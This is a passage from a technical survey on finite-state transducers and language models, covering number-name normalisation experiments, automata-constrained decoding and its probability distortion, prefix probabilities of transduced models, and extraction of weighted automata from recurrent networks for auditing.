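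The few dozen examples for each language included all the numbers from 1 to 30. Each model then named the 500 test numbers twice, once by reasoning and once by writing a program. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got almost none of the names completely right when it wrote a program, and when it reasoned, it did very badly in three of the six languages. Claude Opus 4.8, released eight months later, made apparent errors only in the two Igbo-like languages, where the experiment was faulty.

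The main fault was the badly written rule for "one" in the grammar that supplied the reference answers. The rule put every multiplier starting with the digit 1 before "thousand". For 163,080, the grammar gave the equivalent of "one hundred sixty three thousand eighty", while Opus 4.8 put "thousand" first, consistent with the rest of the number system. Li and Sproat had also accidentally left out the examples for 100,000, 100,001 and 200,000 in these two languages, which might have revealed the odd rule. They know of no human language with such a rule, so they count the model's answers as correct.

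The rule misorders every number from 10,000 to 19,999 and from 100,000 to 199,999, a total of 110,000 numbers, or 11% of the range. An auditor could have proved that this grammar gives every number exactly one name and never changes a digit, but neither proof would have revealed the error. Used as a filter, the grammar would have blocked the model's sensible answers and forced it to give unnatural ones. A transducer guarantees only that its output follows the rules its author wrote, and in this experiment the author's mistake was exposed because the network's answers differed from the grammar's.

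The kind of error that Sproat described in 2022 thus no longer appears in this test. The true error rate in each language could still be about 0.6%, and we can't pool the languages to get a tighter bound, because Li and Sproat used the same 500 numbers in all six. All six tests would therefore miss a model's errors on any rare digit pattern that those numbers lack. And if they drew the numbers evenly from the whole range, about 450 of the 500 had six digits and only about five were below 10,000, although people encounter small numbers most often.

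The test also covers only whole numbers, not dates, units or abbreviations whose reading depends on the sentence. Li and Sproat add that the success required a frontier model with vast training data. Finite-state learning methods like the one that derived the French for 97 could already learn number systems from little data because their designers had built in the arithmetic. Experts still had to write some linguistic rules for them.

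### What builders chose in 2026

Some engineers still start from rules. Yath built the Khmer normaliser entirely from transducers, giving the usual reason that neural models still occasionally read the wrong number. Because the grammar for plain text excludes digits, the normaliser can never pass one through unread, a guarantee that no neural system offers.

The Khmer system's mistakes come from its rules and word lists. Khmer writers often use a dot to separate thousands, so the normaliser reads "503.811" as five hundred and three thousand, eight hundred and eleven, even when the writer meant a decimal. A listener couldn't recover the intended number, so a transducer can make unrecoverable errors too. But this error is predictable, because the rule applies whenever exactly three digits follow the dot. Yath documents the error, and a user can switch the rule off.

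Another mistake was in the reverse grammar, which turns spoken forms back into digits. It lacked a common alternative spelling of "seven". Since the Khmer word for seven means "five-two", the grammar converted seventeen to 15 followed by a stray syllable. Google's older test suite exposed the problem, which Yath's own test cases could not because they all used the standard spelling. Adding the missing spelling fixed every affected number. For ambiguities that no grammar of single expressions can resolve, Yath suggests letting a language model choose among the transducer's readings, as Bakhturina and colleagues did.

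In *StreamTN*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for Chinese voice assistants. They argue that rules take too much manual work and cope poorly with new patterns, such as the chemical formulas and equations that chatbots now produce. Prompting a large language model is too slow for conversation, and the model may hallucinate. They therefore trained a small language model that starts producing output before the input sentence is complete. It scored 0.894 on their benchmark when it received four tokens before producing its first word, and 0.964 when it received the whole sentence first. A widely used rule-based toolkit scored 0.785 with its default rules.

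The comparison favours the network somewhat, because its training examples and the test answers followed the same guidelines, while nobody had adapted the toolkit to them. The score is also a poor measure of unrecoverable errors, because it is based on the share of characters that match the reference. A twenty-character reading with one wrong digit still scores 0.95, even if that digit changes a price or a phone number.

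## What is guaranteed when a transducer is composed with a language model?

When we combine a language model with a finite-state machine, we can prove which outputs are possible, but it can be much harder to compute how probable each one is. This is true whether an automaton restricts which tokens the model can generate next, as Sproat and Jaitly's covering grammar did for a text normaliser, or the model generates text without restriction and a transducer rewrites it.

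### Restricting the next token

Koo, Liu and He (2024) describe the usual method in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. As with the covering grammar, a program follows an automaton for the allowed outputs while the model writes. Before each token, the program masks all forbidden tokens, which means setting their scores to minus infinity so the model can't choose them.

People usually write constraints in characters, but language models generate tokens. Suppose the only allowed output is "five pounds", and the vocabulary contains "five", "fi", "ve", " pounds", " pound" and "s". The token "five" covers four of the acceptor's transitions, and the model can generate the phrase in four different ways. In program code, a single token may contain a variable's name, an equals sign and an opening quotation mark. Forcing the model to split its text where the grammar does can make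 the output worse.

Koo and colleagues solved this problem with composition. They built a detokenising transducer with a loop for each token in the vocabulary, which reads the token and writes its characters one by one. Composing this transducer with the character acceptor and keeping only the token labels gives an acceptor that reads tokens. For "five pounds", the determinised acceptor has five states and six transitions, one for each token in the small vocabulary above. A program can build it before the model starts generating text. Their method did this about 7,000 times faster than an earlier tool that handled tokens with special-purpose code.

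A finite automaton can't check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which occur in program code and JSON. For these, engineers add a parser with a stack, which records the brackets that are still open. The parser may have to test every token in the vocabulary at every step, and current vocabularies have between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving that the stacks that permit a given token form a regular language. One finite automaton can therefore read the stack and look up the whole mask of permitted tokens at once. This method computes masks up to 700 times faster for programming languages, and the model generates text almost as fast as it would without a constraint.

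### What a mask guarantees

With an exact mask, every finished output is in the allowed set, whatever the prompt and however badly the model was trained, because the mask blocks every forbidden token. Li and colleagues mention a faster tool, Syncode, that lacks this guarantee because it checks only the first two grammatical symbols in each token and so lets some invalid tokens through.

Composition does not guarantee that the model can write every allowed string. In an example from Koo and colleagues, the constraint allows any hexadecimal number, but the vocabulary has tokens for the digits 0 to 9 and not for the letters A to F. A limited vocabulary can also create dead ends. If the small vocabulary above lacked the token "s", a model that wrote "five" and then " pound" could not finish. Trimming the token acceptor removes these dead ends before the model can reach them.

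The guarantee covers only finished outputs. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes repeat themselves forever under a constraint, and that smaller models do so more often. For example, a JSON format may allow a text field of any length, so a model can repeat one phrase until it reaches its output limit, leaving out the closing quotation mark and brackets. An auditor can rule this out if the token acceptor has no loops, because every run then ends within a known number of tokens.

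A mask also doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. If the automaton allows any number followed by any currency, the model can still output "six euros" for "£5". To prevent this, the program has to build a new automaton for each input, as Sproat and Jaitly's filter did, and even then errors in the grammar can make the output wrong.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose a model has to read "1/4" aloud, and the grammar allows "one quarter" and "January fourth" but not "one fourth". The model starts with "one" with probability 0.9 and with "January" with probability 0.1. After "one", it continues with "quarter" with probability 0.01 and with "fourth" with probability 0.99. After "January", it always continues with "fourth".

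Both first words can lead to an allowed reading, so the mask does not change their probabilities. If the model generates "one", the mask then blocks "fourth", so the next word must be "quarter". The masked system therefore outputs "one quarter" for "1/4" 90% of the time.

Without the mask, however, the model generates "one quarter" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "January fourth" with probability 0.1. Among the unmasked runs that end in an allowed reading, "January fourth" has probability 0.1/0.109, or about 92%, so the mask has reversed which of the two allowed readings is more likely.

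*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula. Let h(y) be the probability that the model, continuing freely after the text y, ends with an allowed output. Among the runs that end with one, the probability that token v comes next is

P(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y).

In the example, h is 0.109 before the first word, 0.01 after "one" and 1 after "January". The formula gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.109 = 0.083 for "one" and 0.1 × 1/0.109 = 0.917 for "January". A mask depends only on whether h(yv) is zero.

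Weight pushing uses the same formula, with backward weights in place of h. If the model were a weighted automaton, a program could therefore find the right probabilities by solving linear equations. For a neural model, the program would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives another example, using strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If the model assigns all strings the same probability, each of the 17 allowed strings should have probability 1/17. But a masked model starts with 0 half the time and then has to write four more zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2 and each of the other allowed strings with probability 1/32.

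*AdapTrack* (2025) derives how much masking changes the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their total. An output therefore gains most when the model gave forbidden tokens most of the probability at the steps that produce it. "One quarter" gains a factor of 100 because "quarter" had only 1% of the probability after "one", while "January fourth" gains nothing. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having it check tokens proposed by a faster one.

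Distortion doesn't weaken the guarantee about which outputs are possible, but it can make wrong outputs more common and harder to detect. Suppose "1/4" is a date and the model, without a mask, usually writes "one fourth". A program can reject that output because it is outside the grammar. A mask blocks "one fourth", and the model then usually writes "one quarter", which is also wrong but passes the check because the grammar allows it. An error rate measured on the model alone may therefore be a poor estimate of the masked system's error rate.

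### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model generates outputs without a mask and a program discards them until one is valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this gives exactly the right distribution, but that nothing limits the number of attempts. For the reading of "1/4", 10.9% of outputs are valid, so rejection sampling would take about nine attempts on average. If one output in a million were valid, it would take about a million attempts.

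Several methods try to get closer to the right distribution with less computation. ASAp, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses earlier samples to estimate the chance of a valid ending. After a few attempts at "1/4", for example, it could reduce the probability of starting with "one". The accuracy of its estimates is limited by the samples it has collected. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly between outputs so that the long-run distribution is right. *The Parser Already Knows* learns a low-compute correction from the parser's state.

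*GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for good finished outputs, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to bad outputs. This may improve the results, but it changes the model, so an auditor would have to repeat any earlier tests.

None of this is necessary if the grammar allows only a few outputs. A program can calculate the probability of each allowed reading, then either divide each by the total or choose the most probable reading, which here is "January fourth". Bakhturina and colleagues' hybrid normaliser works roughly this way, since its language model scores complete readings.

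### Rewriting the finished text

When a transducer rewrites the model's output, the possible results again depend only on the finite-state part. Suppose a language model writes an answer and a transducer then spells out its numbers for a speech synthesiser. Whatever the model writes, the result is in the transducer's image, which an algorithm can compute exactly. If no string in the image contains a digit, no digit can reach the synthesiser. But a softmax model gives every string some probability, so if the image contains a forbidden string, the whole system gives that string some probability too.

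*Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to calculate the probability of a rewritten string. It treats the original model and a functional transducer together as a new language model over the rewritten strings. We can easily sample from this new model by sampling a string from the original model and rewriting it. Calculating the probability of a given result is harder, because we have to sum the probabilities of all the source strings that the transducer maps to it. If the transducer converts text to lower case, "hello" can come from 32 different spellings, and the original model can produce each spelling with several token sequences.

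To use the combination like an ordinary language model, we also need the probability that the result begins with a given string y. The source strings that produce such a result form what Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call the precover of y. It is usually infinite, because a result that begins with y may continue in any way. Fortunately, a language model can provide the total probability of all strings with a given beginning. It only has to multiply the probabilities of the symbols in that beginning. (This assumes that the model eventually stops with probability 1.)

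They therefore split the precover into two parts. The quotient is a list of shortest beginnings after which every possible continuation also belongs to the precover. The remainder contains any other strings in the precover, which have to be counted one at a time. The probability that the result begins with y is

(total probability of source strings that start with a beginning in the quotient) + (total probability of the strings in the remainder).

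For the lower-case transducer and the target "ab", the quotient consists of "ab", "aB", "Ab" and "AB", and the remainder is empty. The probability that the output starts with "ab" can therefore be computed by adding the prefix probabilities of these four strings, instead of evaluating an infinite sum.

A transducer that changes "bad" to "ungood" needs a remainder. For the target "ba", the source string "ba" counts if it ends there, but not if a "d" follows, because the result then begins with "ungood". An algorithm finds the two parts by trying source strings in order of length:

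1. It starts with the empty string. Only "b" can still lead to a result beginning with "ba", so the algorithm drops every other first letter.
2. It extends "b" in the same way and keeps only "ba".
3. The string "ba" produces the target, but one of its continuations does not. The algorithm puts it in the remainder and tries each possible next letter.
4. It drops "bad". After any other letter, the result will always begin with "ba", so the algorithm adds "baa", "bab", "bac" and so on to the quotient and does not extend them further.

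With a 26-letter alphabet, this gives 25 beginnings and one complete string. If 1% of the model's strings begin with "ba" and 0.4% begin with "bad", then 0.6% of the transformed strings begin with "ba".

The algorithm can make these decisions because the precover is the preimage of a regular language, so a finite acceptor describes it. A beginning belongs in the quotient if it leads to a state from which the determinised acceptor accepts every continuation.

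### When the split is finite

The algorithm finishes only if the quotient and remainder are both finite. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues prove that this is true for every target if the transducer meets two conditions:

- It has no loop that writes nothing.
- Every state is safe. A state is safe if the transducer can accept any input from there, if only finitely many input-output pairs are possible from there, or if all its transitions lead to safe states.

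A transducer that converts tokens to bytes meets both conditions. So does a 21-state transducer that converts DNA to amino acids, reading three DNA letters for each one. Both transducers can accept any input from any state, and the remainder is always empty.

The conditions fail for the Penn Treebank tokeniser, a standard set of rules for splitting English text into words and punctuation marks. It has to look ahead because, for example, it separates a comma from the preceding word unless a digit follows. Only 56 of its 479 states can accept any input, and some of its quotients are infinite. A rule that reduces any run of spaces to a single separator is enough to make a quotient infinite. The output "a", separator, "b" can come from an "a" and a "b" with one or more spaces between them, and each number of spaces gives a separate beginning in the quotient.

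The remainder can be infinite too. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues give the example of a transducer that turns a string of a's into b's if its length is even and into c's if it is odd. For the target "b", every even-length string of a's belongs to the precover, but adding one more "a" always produces a string outside it. The quotient is therefore empty, and the algorithm would have to add up the probabilities of infinitely many strings.

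A finite automaton can still describe an infinite quotient or remainder, and an algorithm can always build that automaton. But a neural model would have to compute a probability for each string the automaton accepts, so the sum would never end.

### Accuracy, speed and lower bounds

Even a finite quotient can be too large to search in full. Under lower-casing, each letter doubles the number of possible source spellings, so a 20-letter target has about a million. In practice, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues prune the search by discarding the least probable candidates at each step, as long as the discarded share of the probability stays within a threshold.

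The table shows the effect for Llama 3.2-1B, a small open language model, on about 7,700 bytes of Wikipedia text. The divergence measures how much the predictions for the next symbol differ from those of the same method with the least pruning, and is 0 if they are identical. The table therefore does not compare the results with the exact distribution.

| Threshold | Tokens to bytes: divergence | Bytes per second | Penn Treebank: divergence | Bytes per second |
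|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 84 | 0.0030 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.0042 | 40 | 0.00037 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.00040 | 12 | 0.000061 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000074 | 2.2 | reference | 0.7 |
| 0.00001 | reference | 0.6 | – | – |

Each tenfold reduction in the threshold makes the program two to six times slower. For GPT-2, the average number of beginnings in the token-to-byte quotient rises from 62 at the loosest threshold to more than 35,000 at the tightest.

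Pruning never adds a string from outside the precover, so the calculated total is a lower bound on the true probability. A lower bound can prove that a forbidden output has at least a certain probability, but not that it is rare. To prove that it is rare, an auditor can instead find a lower bound on the probability of the acceptable outputs, as Wadhwa and colleagues do for one prompt at a time.

### Exact sums and estimates

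In a later paper on estimating these sums, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues show when exact answers are available without a search through source strings. An n-gram model predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. For example, a bigram model over bytes looks only at the last byte, so it needs about 256 states. Composing it with the Penn Treebank transducer gives at most about 123,000 pairs of states. The probability that the result begins with y is then

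α(1) × β(1) + α(2) × β(2) + …, over all states of the composition.

Here α(s) is the total weight of the paths that reach state s on the transition that completes the output y, and β(s) is the backward weight of s. A program can calculate both exactly, even though the precover may need an infinite quotient.

Exact sums are also possible for some models that aren't finite-state. In *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing*, Pasti, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compose a weighted context-free grammar, which can describe nested phrases, with a two-state transducer that turns each string into all its prefixes. The result is another grammar, less than three times as large if each rule in the original has at most two symbols on its right-hand side. An ordinary parser can use it to calculate exact prefix probabilities. For a grammar with 35,016 rules, this took about 2.9 times as long as ordinary parsing.

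Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that the composed machine no longer has finitely many states when the source is a neural language model, because each prediction may depend on the whole text so far. The transducer is the same one used with the bigram model, so the source model is the only reason the sum can no longer be computed exactly.

In a test with the bigram model on one paragraph of Wikipedia text, pruning lost about 48% of the true probability at the tightest threshold and nearly all of it at the loosest.

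Their alternative is to discard candidates at random and give the survivors more weight. A candidate with a weight of 0.02 and a one in ten chance of survival gets a weight of 0.2 if it survives, so its average contribution is still 0.02. The final estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many runs. On ten paragraphs with the bigram model, the best version had a typical error of 17%.

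No exact value was available for GPT-2 with the Penn Treebank transducer, so the pruned results were compared with these estimates. At a threshold of 0.001, pruning gave too low a probability for all ten paragraphs, by factors of about 1.3 to 2,200. Yet at the same threshold, the divergence between next-symbol predictions in the earlier test was only 0.000055. Small losses multiply over a long text, so in a paragraph of 850 bytes, an average loss of 0.24% per byte made the paragraph's probability too low by a factor of seven.

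Random sampling is also much faster than pruning when many source strings are about equally likely. Three DNA triplets encode the amino acid isoleucine, so a chain of 100 isoleucines has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible sources. In a test with a bigram model of DNA, pruning took more than five minutes to reach the 13th amino acid, while sampling reached the 200th in about five seconds.

How much these errors matter depends on the use. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues repeated a published study that used GPT-2's word probabilities to predict how long readers look at each word. Replacing pruning with sampling changed the estimated probability of the whole text by a factor of e¹⁰⁶, or about 10⁴⁶, but the study's conclusions stayed the same. For an audit, neither method replaces the exact sum. A pruned total cannot be too high, but it may be far too low. A sampled estimate has no such bias, but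 any single run can be too high or too low, so an auditor has to repeat the sampling and report a margin of error.

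## Can a transducer be extracted from a trained network, and does a proof about it carry over?

An auditor can build a finite-state machine that imitates a network, called a surrogate, and check the surrogate instead of the network. If a surrogate matched the network on every input, anything an algorithm proved about the surrogate would also be true of the network. Researchers have extracted surrogates from recurrent networks since the early 1990s, mostly as acceptors and rarely as transducers.

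### Clustering hidden states

Lee Giles and colleagues introduced the oldest method. It relies on the fact that strings which a recurrent network treats alike often leave it with similar hidden states. Marzouk describes the steps that methods of this kind share:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states into clusters, each of which becomes one state of the automaton.
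3. For each cluster and input symbol, find the cluster that the network moves to next. If members of a cluster move to different ones, choose the most common destination.
4. Merge any states from which the automaton accepts exactly the same continuations.

Suppose a toy network reads a string of a's and must classify its length as odd or even. Its hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0.1. Each "a" changes h to 0.975 − 0.95h, and the network outputs "odd" if h is above 0.52. The first few values are 0.1, 0.88, 0.139, 0.843 and 0.174. For strings of up to 20 letters, h is between 0.10 and 0.36 if the length is even and between 0.65 and 0.88 if it is odd. Clustering these values therefore gives two groups, and each "a" leads from one to the other. The resulting automaton has two states and gives the right answer for every length.

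The network gets every odd length from 59 upwards wrong. Each letter brings h 5% closer to 0.5, and after 59 letters it is only 0.519, so the network answers "even". Marzouk points out that if each symbol brings hidden states closer together, a network eventually can't distinguish long strings. An automaton extracted from short strings doesn't show this failure.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the hidden states. In 1996, Omlin and Giles split the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which worked for networks with eight units. With 50 units and only two intervals for each, there are 2⁵⁰ possible regions, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this on networks with at least 50 units in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, and extraction was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The partial automata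 often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of 1,000 letters.

### Learning by asking the network questions

Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that the automaton is correct or gives a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

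L\* keeps a table with a row for each beginning it has tried and a column for each ending. If two rows differ, the two beginnings must lead to different states. With the toy network as teacher, L\* first queries the empty string and "a". The answers are "even" and "odd", so it needs two states. The answer for "aa" is "even" again, so L\* treats a second "a" as leading back to the first state. After these three membership queries, it proposes the same two-state automaton that clustering found. A perfect teacher would return the string of 59 a's as a counterexample, and L\* would eventually find the 59-state automaton that matches this network exactly.

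We can answer a membership query by running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. A program explores the proposed automaton and the rough one in parallel until it finds a string they classify differently, then runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L\*, and if the rough one is wrong, the program splits one of its regions. The search ends when the two automata are equivalent, but Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

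The method works well when the network has learned a small automaton. It recovered the right language in under two seconds from networks trained on each of the seven Tomita grammars, which are standard test languages whose automata have at most five states. In Marzouk's comparison on these grammars, it was faster and more accurate than clustering or equal intervals. It also recovered the exact language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata.

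A finite automaton can check nested brackets only up to a fixed depth, so an automaton extracted for this task can only be an approximation. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on bracketed strings and gave each extraction 400 seconds. The extracted automata could handle brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When they used random sampling to find counterexamples instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three.

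For language models, the teacher's answers are probabilities, and a network can give a slightly different next-symbol distribution after every string. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore treats two probabilities as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. This makes grouping harder, because 0.30 and 0.38 count as equal, and so do 0.38 and 0.46, but 0.30 and 0.46 do not. The program has to split groups until every pair within a group is within the tolerance.

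The tolerance also limits what a proof about the surrogate can show about the network. If the network gives "euros" a probability of 0.1 after some prefix and the surrogate gives it 0, the two still count as equal. We could then prove that the surrogate never writes "euros", even though the network writes it one time in ten after that prefix.

The method recovered the exact structure of automata with four, five and nine states from networks trained on them, and the surrogate always predicted the same next symbol as the network. It did much worse on a network trained to spell English verbs letter by letter. The surrogate had 4,999 states and disagreed with the network about the most likely next letter 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a simple 6-gram model.

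### Reconstructing an automaton from a table of weights

Another approach uses a Hankel matrix, a table that gives the weight of every string formed by joining a beginning to an ending. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* uses a convenient example, in which a string of n a's has the weight 2ⁿ − 1. That 2019 paper learns the automaton by queries, but we can also read it directly from the table:

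| Beginning | Ending ε | Ending a | Ending aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| aa | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| aaa | 7 | 15 | 31 |

From the third row on, each row is 3 times the row above it minus 2 times the row above that. For example, 15 = 3 × 7 − 2 × 3. Only the first two rows are independent, however far we extend the table, so its rank is 2.

The automaton has one state for each independent row and starts in the state for ε. The first column gives the final weights, which are 0 for state ε and 1 for state a. Reading "a" leads from state ε to state a with weight 1. The row for "aa" isn't a state, but it equals 3 times row a minus 2 times row ε, so reading "a" from state a leads back to state a with weight 3 and to state ε with weight −2. For "aaa", the paths that end in state a have weights 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × (−2) × 1 = −2, which add up to the correct value, 7.

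One state wouldn't be enough, because a one-state automaton multiplies the weight by a fixed number each time it reads a given letter, and so can't get from 0 to 1. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) uses the general theorem, from the 1970s, that a weighted automaton can compute a function exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank. That rank is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

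The theorem also shows which functions have no exact surrogate. Suppose a network gives weight 1 to strings of n a's followed by n b's, and 0 to everything else. In the part of the table with beginnings a, aa, aaa and endings b, bb, bbb, the entries are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the three rows are linearly independent. The same pattern continues for longer beginnings and endings, so the table has infinite rank and the network has no exact surrogate.

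To extract an automaton from a network, Ayache and colleagues sample a few hundred beginnings and endings, then use the network to compute the weight of every combination, without needing access to its internals. But small irregularities in these weights raise the rank of the table. If the network gave "aaaa" the weight 15.1 instead of 15 in the example, the first three rows would be independent and the automaton would need a third state. A singular value decomposition helps by breaking the table into independent patterns and measuring the size of each. Here the sizes are about 18.8, 0.7 and 0.007, so the third pattern is probably noise and we can drop it. The automaton is then only an approximation, and it may give some strings negative "probabilities".

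*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) combines such a table with L\*-style queries and uses the network's hidden states to decide where to look for counterexamples. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) also builds its automaton from Hankel tables, but assumes a teacher that can answer equivalence queries exactly. Okudono and colleagues say that no procedure can do this for recurrent networks in general. When they trained a network to measure how deeply brackets were nested, their automata captured its behaviour only to a depth of one or two, depending on how thoroughly the program searched.

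A proof about a weighted automaton carries over to one kind of network, the linear second-order recurrent network. A second-order network computes its new hidden state from products of the old hidden state and the current input, and it is linear if it applies no further function to these products. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) prove in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that such a network is equivalent to a weighted automaton with as many states as the network has hidden units. We can copy the weights directly from one to the other.

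The hidden number in the toy network follows a linear rule of this kind if we add a second unit that always holds 1. The network's Hankel matrix has rank 2, so the exact values for zero, one, two and three letters are enough to reconstruct a two-state weighted automaton. Like the network, this automaton gives 0.519 after 59 letters, so it reproduces the fault that clustering missed. However, most networks in language software aren't linear, and even for a linear one, no algorithm can decide in general whether there is a string whose weight exceeds a given threshold.

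### Fitting weights to a chosen shape

If we already know which states and transitions we want, we only have to choose the weights. Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, choose them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over strings drawn from the network, of

ln(network's probability of the string / automaton's probability of the string).

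For an ordinary deterministic automaton, the best weight for symbol x in state q is the expected number of times the network outputs x while the automaton is in q, divided by the expected number of times the network outputs any symbol while the automaton is in q. Sampling strings from the network gives estimates of both numbers.

Even with the best weights, a surrogate may be misleading if its automaton has the wrong states and transitions. Suppose a network writes "£ five pounds" with probability 0.7 and "€ five euros" with probability 0.3, and we choose an automaton in which both signs lead to the same state, as in the faulty currency normaliser. After "five", the best weights are 0.7 for "pounds" and 0.3 for "euros". The surrogate therefore writes "£ five euros" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, although the network never does.

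The divergence is finite only if the automaton allows every string that the network can generate. A softmax network gives every string a nonzero probability, so the divergence is infinite for any automaton that forbids "euros". Suresh and colleagues can still fit an automaton restricted to certain strings, such as the phrases people use to set an alarm, by considering only the network's probabilities for those strings, but the automaton then approximates a restricted version of the network.

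A small divergence does limit how much two models can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is D, the two models' probabilities for any set of outputs differ by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.0002 and the surrogate never produces a forbidden output, the network produces one at most 1% of the time. A divergence that small is hard to reach for whole strings; in the currency example, D is about 0.61.

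### Neural induction of transducers

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract transducers from networks trained on real language data for three tasks: inflecting words, converting spelling to sound, and replacing historical spellings with standard ones. They designed the network to make extraction easier because they wanted to build accurate transducers automatically.

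The first step is to decide which part of the output belongs to each input symbol. Ginn and colleagues start with an arbitrary alignment for each training pair, then repeatedly remove one pair's alignment and draw a new one that favours matches common in the rest of the data. When "run" becomes "runs", the final "s" has no matching input letter. They attach it to a neighbouring letter, for example by letting "n" produce "ns", because a transition that reads nothing could give the transducer a choice of paths.

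Ginn and colleagues then train a simple recurrent network with one layer, rather than an LSTM, whose memory cells make extraction harder. At each step, the network must predict the next piece of output from its hidden state and the next input symbol, the same information that a transducer's transition depends on. A penalty on large weights helps keep small differences between hidden states from growing, so the states form tighter groups.

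Unlike a network, which gives some output for any string, a transducer gives none if a transition is missing. The training words don't show every transition the transducer will need, so Ginn and colleagues also run the network on artificial inputs, such as known words with new combinations of grammatical tags. They cluster all the hidden states with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.

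Some clusters contain conflicting transitions, meaning that their members write different outputs or lead to different clusters for the same input symbol. If at least two of the conflicting transitions are common enough, the program trains a simple classifier to split the cluster. It then rechecks the clusters that lead to the split one, because the split may have created new conflicts in them. The program drops rare conflicting transitions, removes unreachable states and merges equivalent ones.

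The table gives the average percentage of test words that each kind of transducer got exactly right. OSTIA is a classical algorithm that arranges the training pairs in a tree and merges states whenever no training pair contradicts the merge. The data-driven version considers the states in a different order. Some OSTIA runs reached a one-day time limit.

| Task | Languages | OSTIA | Data-driven OSTIA | Extracted from network | Written by experts |
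|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 16 | 17 | 76 | 90 |
| Spelling to sound | 15 | 6 | 9 | 33 | – |
| Historical spelling | 7 | 44 | 43 | 51 | – |

The extracted transducers beat both versions of OSTIA on inflection in every language except Swahili. They matched the experts' transducers in Cebuano and Tajik but did not beat them in any language, and in Ingrian they scored 44% against the experts' 93%. An expert needs about forty hours to write such a transducer. On historical spelling, the extracted transducers beat OSTIA in only four of the seven languages, and leaving every word unchanged would score 37%.

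Converting spelling to sound was difficult because the network reads from left to right and has to output a sound for the "c" in "cent" before it reads the "e". For inflection, the grammatical tags come first, so the required form is specified from the start. Ginn and colleagues suggest delaying the output or extracting a bimachine, which also reads from right to left.

To test whether their training objective mattered, they also trained networks on the same data to predict the next aligned pair or to tell correct pairs from incorrect ones. On four datasets, no objective was consistently best. Leaving out the artificial inputs lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points on the inflection and spelling-to-sound data.

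The extracted transducers are much larger than hand-written ones. The one extracted for Cebuano has 280 states, while the expert's has 30, yet both got 96 of the 111 test words right.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Ginn and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of the transducer's outputs that are correct. An auditor who wants to learn about the network needs to know the transducer's fidelity, the share of outputs on which it agrees with the network. The two can differ a lot, and two steps in the extraction method may raise accuracy while lowering fidelity. For the training words, the transitions produce the correct output even if the network would have produced something else. Dropping rare transitions can also remove some of the network's actual behavior.

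Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, measured fidelity for two LSTM classifiers, one that assigns news titles to seven topics and one that detects toxic comments. They clustered the networks' output probabilities into 40 states for the news titles and 20 for the comments, and counted how often each word led from one state to another.

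Most words are too rare for this. The news data contain about 206,000 words, of which 20,317 are distinct, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of these distinct words occur no more than about twice. For most states, therefore, the data contain no example of a transition on a given rare word. If the automaton gives these missing transitions a weight of zero, it agrees with the news classifier on only 26% of test titles. Estimating them from similar states raises agreement to 80%, and further adjustments raise it to 84%. For toxic comments, the final agreement is 94%.

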